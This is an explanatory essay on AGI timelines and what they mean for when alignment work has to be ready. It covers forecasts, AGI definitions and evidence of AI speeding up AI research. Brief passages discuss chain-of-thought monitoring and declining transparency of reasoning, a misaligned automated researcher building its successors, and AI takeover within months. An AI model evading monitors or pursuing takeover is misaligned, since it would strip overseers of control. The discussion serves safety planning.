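# Whether the last AI systems before artificial general intelligence are already being built, and what that means for the timing of alignment work

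## What the claim says and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Some researchers and company leaders think the systems now in training are the last, or nearly the last, before AGI. Others expect many more years of development, and some think AGI will need a kind of system that nobody has built yet. The dispute most directly affects work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. A researcher with two years to work on alignment would probably choose different projects from one with twenty.

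### How a developer makes a leading model

A leading AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer starts with random weights and runs an automatic procedure that adjusts them. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and the procedure shifts the weights towards values that would have made each prediction better. The science journalist George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, explains that predicting text well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

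A model fresh from pretraining continues text, but is not yet very good at answering questions or finishing tasks. To improve it, developers show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and receives a score, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, an October 2026 review of AI forecasts, Todd counts pretraining and reinforcement learning as two of four drivers of progress. The other two add ability without changing the model's weights. Developers let the model compute for longer on each question, and they surround it with software ("scaffolding") that lets it use tools and work through many steps as an agent.

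Testing usually begins before training has finished. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities such as skill at cyberattacks, and check how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat. If the results are bad, the developer may train it further. Meanwhile, the company's engineers and researchers start using it. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies, so the early users include the people building the next model. Public release comes last. The generation ends when a successor takes over as the developer's leading model, and by then the successor may have been in training for some time.

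A developer's best model is therefore often used inside the company before its public release. Testing causes part of the delay, but cost probably causes more, because serving a very large model to millions of customers takes far more hardware than serving it to a few thousand staff. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and within days it disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records OpenAI's account that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proposed proof, and that Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof had not yet been independently checked. Anyone judging OpenAI's progress by Astra was therefore overlooking a more capable model. The gap between internal and public models could widen if developers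 slow the release of frontier models on safety grounds without fully halting research, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

The cycle also limits how fast new ideas take effect, because a better training algorithm doesn't improve any model until someone trains with it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats this delay as one of two main obstacles to very rapid self-improvement by AI, since each new generation could take months to train, though it argues that more efficient algorithms could shorten the runs. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, first included the delay in its model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which made the fastest scenarios less likely.

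### Three readings of the claim

"Developers are already building the last generation before AGI" can mean at least three things. It can be a claim about timing, that the successor to the model now in training will be AGI. People also use similar words for a claim about design, that AGI will be a scaled-up version of today's kind of system, whenever it comes. Others use them for a claim about labour, that today's models will do most of the work of building AGI.

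These can come apart completely. Imagine a company with one model in training, and three ways its future might go.

- The next model after this one is AGI, but it runs on a new learning method that human researchers worked out largely without AI help. The timing reading is true. The design and labour readings are false.
- AGI arrives in twenty years, eight generations on. It is a neural network that went through pretraining and reinforcement learning like its predecessors, only with vastly more computation, and people and later models did nearly all the work. Only the design reading is true.
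- Thousands of copies of today's models spend several years on research and come up with a system that works on quite different principles, and that system is AGI. Two more ordinary models come out in the meantime, neither of them much better. Only the labour reading is true.

The readings partly support each other. If today's models could do most of the research, AGI would probably come sooner, leaving less time for anyone to invent a different kind of system. But each reading needs different evidence. High scores on capability tests, for instance, are rather weak evidence of how much research labour AI can take over. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, partly because such tests may not reflect real research work.

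### What forecasters mean by AGI

The timing reading has no definite meaning until someone defines AGI. After Astra's release, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped introduce the term, disagreed with both. OpenAI had earlier defined AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work, and 凤凰网科技 reports that Legg did not think Astra met even that standard.

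Others think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because language models can take on an open-ended set of tasks. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn much better than today's models from far less text. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Neither versatility nor proficiency is enough alone, because a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but not very good.

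Forecasters have responded by naming more specific milestones. Legg defines two in a podcast interview, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds can, including exceptional work such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, uses a standard for AGI closer to Legg's full version. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", which a system would pass if it could derive general relativity after being trained only on what people knew in 1911 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within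 Three Years*).

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records at prediction). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. First, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by the standard of 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Second, running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Respondents gave the year in which they expected more than half of the panel to agree that such a system exists. A system with the required abilities would therefore not count if it cost too much, if its developer had not put it on sale, or if the panel was not yet convinced.

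The AI Futures Project has largely abandoned the word AGI and keeps it only as a loose label for a set of milestones. Three of these milestones recur in the debate.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Engineers could still be useful at that point, since a company with both engineers and AI might do better than a company with only one of them. Under the fuller test in *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), an AI placed in a present-day company would have to keep the coding work going as fast as human coders could without any AI, while using at most 5% of the company's computing power.

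The term "Superhuman AI Researcher" extends the comparison from coding to research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the threshold roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Beyond coding, such an AI needs "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

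Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of intellectual work. AI Futures Project's test for this milestone is whether the system, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. Full automation of AI research probably comes earlier, according to *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, because an AI can dominate every expert only when it has no weaknesses left relative to people. Poor vision, for example, might not prevent a system from doing AI research.

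### How the same expectations produce different dates

Two forecasters can expect exactly the same events and still give different dates for AGI because they define it differently. Suppose both expect that in two years AI will manage the ordinary cognitive tasks of most people. In year three, they think, a company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI, and in year four the same will be true of researchers. In year six AI will match top experts at nearly everything, but at ten times the cost of hiring them. By year nine the price will have fallen and a panel of experts will accept that AGI exists. Asked how far away AGI is, the forecaster who uses Legg's definition of minimal AGI answers "two years", and the one who uses the Forecasting Research Institute's definition answers "nine".

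Real surveys show wider gaps. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by AI Futures Project, put the median date for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task at 2047, and the median date for all occupations becoming fully automatable at 2116. A machine that beats people at every task would seemingly be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap probably doesn't reflect a real difference in what respondents expect. Their answers also shifted a good deal depending on whether the question fixed a year and asked for a probability, or fixed a probability and asked for a year.

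Conditions attached to a forecast also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert year, 2050, applies only if AGI by the institute's definition arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. A person with exactly those views would give AGI a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050 and a 60% chance (three quarters of 80%) of arriving by 2065, the survey's upper-quartile year. Without the condition, the date by which that person would give AGI a 50% chance of arriving is around 2057. This treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, which they are not, but it gives a sense of how much the condition changes the date.

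The AI Futures Project bases its dates on the assumption that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. The group adopted this rule in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, after acknowledging that it had been unclear and that some of its forecasters had assumed the opposite of what its documents implied. Someone who shares the group's view of the technology but expects a long regulatory pause should give a later date.

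### Christiano's prosaic AGI

The design reading does not depend on a date. In alignment research, it goes back to an essay that Paul Christiano published in November 2016. Christiano used the phrase "prosaic AGI" for a system that could replicate human behaviour and be built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. It would use the learning methods of 2016, with much more computation and many details filled in. The essay sketched a large neural network that reproduces fast human thinking, combined with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and trained as a whole with some form of reinforcement learning. It predates the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

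Christiano claimed less than the design reading does. In the essay, he put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%, and argued this was enough to make it the main focus of alignment research. One reason was that nobody knew how to align such a system. Reinforcement learning can optimise a quantity that is easy to calculate, such as profit, but researchers had no ready way to make it pursue what people want. Another reason was that AGI would more likely be prosaic if it came within ten or twenty years. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times more if AI arrived within fifteen years than if it arrived later.

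The essay also answered the objection that it is too early to work on a system whose details are unknown. In the worst case, each possible design needs an entirely different alignment method. A researcher who works on the most likely design then has a probability *p* of working on the right one. Knowing the design in advance would raise that probability to 1, which would multiply the value of the work by at most 1/*p*. If the most likely design has a one-in-four chance, waiting to find out can make the work at most four times as valuable, and waiting uses up time. Christiano thought that the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on such details, which would make the gain smaller still.

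Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence first. Christiano replied that claims of impossibility are very hard to establish because they must rule out every possible solution, but that this one would be well worth proving if it were true, since developers would then need to coordinate to avoid building such systems. Ten years later, while setting out a new research plan, Christiano thought the essay a good description of AI in 2026. That seems fair as a description of the systems, although the essay treated reinforcement learning as the main method, and today it follows a long stage of pretraining on text.

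### Why the date matters to alignment

Christiano's argument is a reason to start alignment work before anyone knows when AGI will come. The date still matters, because developers apply different alignment methods at different stages of building a model. They can add some methods after training, such as restricting what the model can access or using a second system to monitor it. Other methods have to be ready before the model is trained. For example, a method that changes the pretraining data is of little use once pretraining is over.

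Chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning to detect unwanted aims or plans, works only if the model reasons in a form that people can read. The DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind set up in 2026, has published an essay by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan that argues for keeping models' reasoning readable. The two researchers saw a worrying decline in the transparency of Astra's reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, they think the industry can keep building more capable models as long as developers build in safeguards for transparency at the design stage. A monitoring team that starts work after the developer has settled on an unreadable design may have no reasoning it can read.

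Research also needs lead time, the interval between finishing a piece of work and being able to use it in training or testing a leading model. Suppose a project takes eighteen months and its lead time is another six. The resulting method will be ready in twenty-four months, too late for a model that starts pretraining in twenty. Ordinarily, developers can include it in the next model. But if the model that starts in twenty months is AGI, they will have no later chance to include the method before AGI exists.

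The relevant model may also come earlier than AGI. If a company hands its research to AI systems, those systems will shape later ones, and any flaw in their aims could carry over. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. Work on that problem has to be done by the time the first such researcher is trained, which could be years before any panel agrees that AGI has arrived.

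## The case that the last systems before AGI are already being built

The most detailed argument that AGI is only a few models away is that AI is speeding up AI research. The leading companies already have models better than the ones they sell, and their staff use them for a growing share of the research on the next ones. At this faster pace, a few more generations would be enough to reach AI that can do the research without people. That AI would improve its successors faster still, and systems that outperform human experts at nearly everything would soon follow.

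The AI Futures Project made the fullest version of this argument in November 2026. Each step has some evidence, but the later steps have less.

### Better internal models and faster research

OpenAI says it had an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra within days of Astra's release. Public models are improving quickly too. Tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recently set a record of 174, which is higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart,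 2026). If internal models are better still, outsiders are underestimating the field's progress.

It is less clear that a better internal model gives a company a lasting advantage. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that Google DeepMind's latest public models have caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although many people thought its internal models were weaker. That would be surprising if internal models were already the main driver of progress. Tadepalli accepts that DeepMind's internal models may still be behind.

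In September 2026, OpenAI described how its researchers use AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now handled much of that work. But people still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers handed over. Owen (2026) likewise answers "No" to the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which reports Epoch AI's first results from a test of research automation. The argument requires only that AI is already doing enough of the work to bring that automation closer.

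The evidence for this comes mainly from METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project converted these figures into a single estimate of AI's contribution. If progress runs at 1.9 times the historical rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI help alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. A little under 40% of current progress (0.7 out of 1.9) would then be due to AI.

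Lifland and colleagues stress that this is a much stronger claim than saying that AI makes staff 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster researchers don't create more of it. Tadepalli once calculated that researchers would have to work about seven times faster to make overall progress 1.6 times faster.

Tadepalli now doubts that AI caused so much of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more effective has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR did not rule out that Anthropic had done this. Tadepalli expects the extra computing power to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI help does. With an even split, the AI-driven pace would be about 1.45, which is still substantial but well below the number the AI Futures Project used in its forecast.

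### The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project announced that all its authors expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. METR's report influenced them more than any other source. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

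"Likely" here does not mean "almost certain". In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast discussion published later that month, Patel asked Kokotajlo why extreme superintelligence seemed more than 50% likely within the next few years. Kokotajlo replied that companies were getting close to fully automating AI research, which he said was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027 and might otherwise happen in 2028 or 2029.

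Like the group's earlier dates, the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the group wants one. If a slowdown happens and 2028 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that would not show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

Some people outside the group have moved in the same direction. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he writes that he would be surprised if companies pressed ahead and still had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. The article also reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months at the present pace. Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter but worries that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a serious possibility.

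### How the group arrived at its dates

The AI Futures Project used five simple extrapolations and one large simulation to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, and the dates range from February 2027 to mid-2028. The group published quickly because it thought the subject was urgent, and it warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

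The research taste method extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line until AI is good enough at choosing and interpreting experiments to replace the best human researchers. It gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The method is cautious in assuming no further acceleration, but it also depends on an estimate of AI's current research taste, and the group's main simulation usually starts from a higher estimate.

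**Labour uplift.** Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. The group extended the uplift that Anthropic's staff report for themselves along an exponential curve, and reached mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows how such a calculation works, using the easier milestone of Automated Coder. The quantity that grows exponentially is uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means no help at all. If uplift is now *u*, the milestone needs *U*, and the doubling time is *d*, the wait is

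*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 therefore had to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time closer to three and a half months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. That figure shortens the wait to 15 months and moves the date to November 2027, so a small disagreement about the doubling time shifts the forecast by six months.

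Researchers may also overstate uplift in surveys. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported uplift had reached 12 by October 2026. Tadepalli argues that even an uplift of 7 would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, which few of those researchers would probably accept. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3. The uplift over having no AI should be higher, since the comparison was with an older model.

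**Anthropic's automation levels.** Anthropic has published a graph showing how the share of its research and development work that AI does at each of several levels of automation has changed over time. Extending the trends gives a date of late 2027. Again, this method ignores any speedup from automation itself. The date could still be too early if the tasks that people do now are the hardest to automate, and OpenAI's experience with high-level planning suggests that some of them are.

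The group estimates that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index now multiplies the speed of software research by a larger factor than it used to. The method extrapolates the growth of that factor in a straight line. It gives a date of December 2027 if the staff reports of uplift are accurate. It gives July 2027 if AI did almost no automation a year ago and the whole speed-up has come since, because the same rise would then have taken less time.

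Tom Davidson's toy model assumes a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI systems find better algorithms, which make them better at finding more, without needing more chips. The model then predicts superintelligence in about a year, which implies a Superhuman AI Researcher sometime in 2027. This result depends mostly on the assumed feedback loop, so the model is of little use to anyone who doubts that the loop will occur.

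The group's main model simulates the future many times, with different values for uncertain quantities. For this forecast, the group kept only the runs in which AI had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the historical rate by November 2026. Among these runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. That is sooner than on the research-taste line, partly because automation keeps speeding up research and partly because the AI in these runs starts with better research taste. In the median run, AI matches a median human researcher by September 2026.

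The February date deserves the least confidence. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would have sped up progress this much by November. So the filter keeps a small and unusual set of runs from a model that had just failed a test. When the group added a second condition, that the AI-driven pace was 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because AI's contribution had typically grown faster than that in the runs that met the first condition. The group investigated why its model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

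Most of the other results fall in the second half of 2027, but their agreement is limited evidence because nearly all the methods start from measurements or staff reports at one company. If Anthropic's staff overstate their speed-up, or METR overestimated AI's contribution, several of the dates would move later.

### What company leaders expect

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reaches a similar view without giving a date. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he describes "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do it faster. On this view, the next few years' systems would bring jumps in ability at least as large as those since 2023 and would increasingly drive their own development. OpenAI's plans fit this expectation, since it has made building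 an automated AI researcher part of its first priority. Pachocki also writes that the company has held back from improving its models specifically for mathematics research because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seemed more urgent.

This supports the labour reading of the claim, that AI will do most of the work of building AGI, although Pachocki is talking about future systems as well as today's. It also supports the design reading, because Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up, and thinks AI keeps getting more intelligent as developers train it on larger computers. None of this shows whether the next model will be AGI.

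In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that "Powerful AI" is likely if the scaling laws, which relate computing power to ability, hold for another year or two. He also calls such AI "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay notes that AI already writes most of the code at major AI companies, and that its ability to build better AI could add to rapid economic growth. Anthropic officially expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make that prediction precise enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true.

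Amodei's confidence depends a lot on the deadline. In an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years and expected AI to do software engineering end to end within one or two years. His remaining doubt was partly about wars and corporate turmoil, and partly about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

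The interview also shows why Amodei expects AGI to come from the present kind of system. In 2017 he wrote an internal document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which held that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and a few techniques that keep training stable. He still believes this and thinks reinforcement learning now scales much as pretraining did. The essay and the interview therefore support the timing reading loosely and the design reading more directly.

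Google DeepMind's two best-known forecasters use different standards for AGI. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Minimal AGI only has to match most people at ordinary cognitive tasks, so it could arrive well before AI that can replace the best researchers at an AI company. Demis Hassabis, whose standard is closer to Legg's full AGI, was reported in October to expect AGI within two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. If minimal AGI arrived in the middle of 2027, Legg's gap of three to six years between minimal and full AGI would put full AGI between 2030 and 2033. Hassabis therefore seems to expect something like full AGI sooner than Legg does, even though Legg's date for minimal AGI is earlier. Neither forecast depends on today's models doing most of the research.

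The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, predicts "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. The prediction could turn out right by Greg Brockman's standard and wrong by Hassabis's, so it doesn't really support any of the three readings.

None of these forecasts quite supports the literal timing reading, that the successor to the model now in training will be AGI. If a new leading model arrives every four to six months, two or three more generations would fit between December 2026 and the end of 2027, and perhaps nine by the end of Hassabis's range. "Nearly the last" is a fair description if AGI arrives by the end of 2027, but an exaggeration if it arrives at the end of Hassabis's range.

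### From automated research to general ability

The weakest step in the argument comes after the Superhuman AI Researcher. METR's report covers how fast AI is improving and how much it helps with AI research. As Tadepalli argues, the report contains no evidence about whether an automated researcher could quickly produce AI that beats experts in every other field. People who expect AGI to take much longer often dispute that it could. An AI that excels at AI research can test a new training method and see the result fairly soon. But getting better at drug development or running a factory may require data that nobody has collected yet, some of which could take months or years to collect.

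Present AI systems need far more data than people do to learn a skill. Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate, probably by a lot, once AI has taken over AI research, and this weakness to "melt away relatively quickly". The new systems would learn flexibly from all sorts of experience, so nobody would have to prepare a large dataset for every occupation. That might be true, but it is a prediction about what the automated researchers will discover.

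Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was the other guest on Patel's November podcast. Erdil puts the chance that a software-only feedback loop will run for many orders of magnitude over the next three years at only 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil considers this their main difference. The two agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that even the lower probability makes the situation serious.

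The forecast's dates leave little time for this step. Most of the simple methods place the Superhuman AI Researcher between July and December 2027. If they are right, the remaining improvement would have to take less than six months for Top-Expert-Dominating AI to arrive before 2028. The filtered model's February date leaves about ten months, but that date has the weakest basis. The lower half of the 35 to 65% range is therefore easier to defend than the upper half.

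Progress in AI research may also outpace progress elsewhere. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. The index that METR used to measure Anthropic's acceleration consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable results, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Amodei had the same concern about work that is hard to check, but also sees training on checkable tasks already improving performance on other tasks. Good judgement about which experiment to run next is hard to measure, so the problem could also slow the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher.

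### What insiders know and what they gain

Unlike outsiders, company leaders know how unreleased models perform, how much computing power goes to experiments and whether the latest training runs met expectations. Pachocki's expectation rests on "internal results" that the essay does not describe. METR had access to some of Anthropic's internal data, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for judging its main conclusions, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up their research. As 凤凰网 explains, readers can check the faster rise in test scores against a published curve, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgement on AI's share of the acceleration.

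This is a good reason to give insiders' forecasts more weight than their published evidence alone would justify. But insiders also gain from being believed, because a company that seems close to AGI can more easily raise money, hire researchers and get the attention of governments. OpenAI published Pachocki's essay and its account of research agents on the same day, and the programmer Willison (2026) remarked of the company that recursive self-improvement seemed to be "their new AGI".

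Insiders can also be sincere but mistaken. The economist Moll, quoted by Fortune (2026), suggests that AI insiders predict explosive economic growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the technology industry to the whole economy. AI companies employ many programmers, and programming is one of the things AI does best. Someone who watches agents transform that work every day could easily overestimate how soon they will transform work in hospitals or law firms.

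Self-interest doesn't explain everything leaders say. Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and Amodei wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. Both positions could cost their companies money. Leaders can also believe AGI is close and still limit their spending. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying more computing power if AGI was so close, but a company that bought enough for AGI in 2027 might go bankrupt if AGI didn't arrive until 2029.

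New models will provide a better check. If AI is speeding up its own development, the next generation should arrive sooner, or improve more, than the old trend predicts, and should then shorten the cycle again. Outsiders can follow this through public releases, but only after a delay, and the acceleration would be harder to see if a company held a model back for safety reasons.

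## The case that AGI is still many years away

A forecaster can expect fast progress in AI and still think AGI is a long way off. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, predicts that by 2027 AI will beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, but Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If developers keep releasing a leading model every four to six months, roughly 27 to 40 more generations will come out by then.

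### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them about AGI, using a demanding definition. The system must be affordable, already on sale, and better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

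The superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. Without that assumption, the chance is about 20% (a quarter of 80%), so even this panel sees a real possibility of AGI within thirteen years.

Those percentages show how unsure the typical expert is, but not how much the experts disagree, which on some questions is a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2025 survey of the same panel about the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. One quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter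 gave only 30%. OpenAI disclosed a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than a year after the survey results came out.

Few of the panellists seem to think AI is overrated. When the institute asked how AI in 2040 would compare with past technologies, experts on average gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, a 24% chance with agriculture, and an 11% chance with the rise of humans. That adds up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040, ten years before the median date for AGI.

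The panel answered before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and before METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. It had also previously underestimated near-term progress. When the survey opened, AI could complete software tasks with 80% reliability if they took a skilled person up to about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that limit to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. After a survey in late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* acknowledged that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

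The autumn results would probably lead the panel to give earlier dates, but perhaps not much earlier. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts' average rating of AI's likely impact rose by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. That question was not about AGI, but people whose ratings changed so little during nine months of rapid progress have probably not changed their AGI forecasts from 2050 to 2028 since. The panel's known forecasting errors are also on tests that a computer can score, where people with long timelines expect AI to improve fastest.

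### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score each attempt, as it can with a repaired program. Nobody can score the choice of a research question in the same way, and it may take months to learn whether it was a good choice.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and full access to the web. It could not look up the human team's findings, because they were not yet public. The human team then reviewed the agent's paper as it would any conference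 submission.

The human reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first proposed directions were close to those the human teams had taken. But they soon ruled out their own ideas based on tests with small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same problems came up.

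Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both models are older than Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the experiment may understate what agents can do. Still, the result fits OpenAI's description of its own research in September, when staff were handing over very little high-level planning.

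In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a commentary for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan consider whether AI could speed up its own development without getting better at open-ended research. They expect quick gains on measurable goals, such as making AI systems more efficient, but don't think these will lead to explosive progress. They may underrate efficiency, since halving the computation needed to train a given model helps a company about as much as doubling its supply of chips. If more effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) keeps producing more capable models, as Amodei expects, agents with poor research judgement could still help developers make substantial progress.

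The judgement may also improve with training aimed at it, and Kapoor and Narayanan want to measure how quickly. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still described "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks.

### Experiments, data and power

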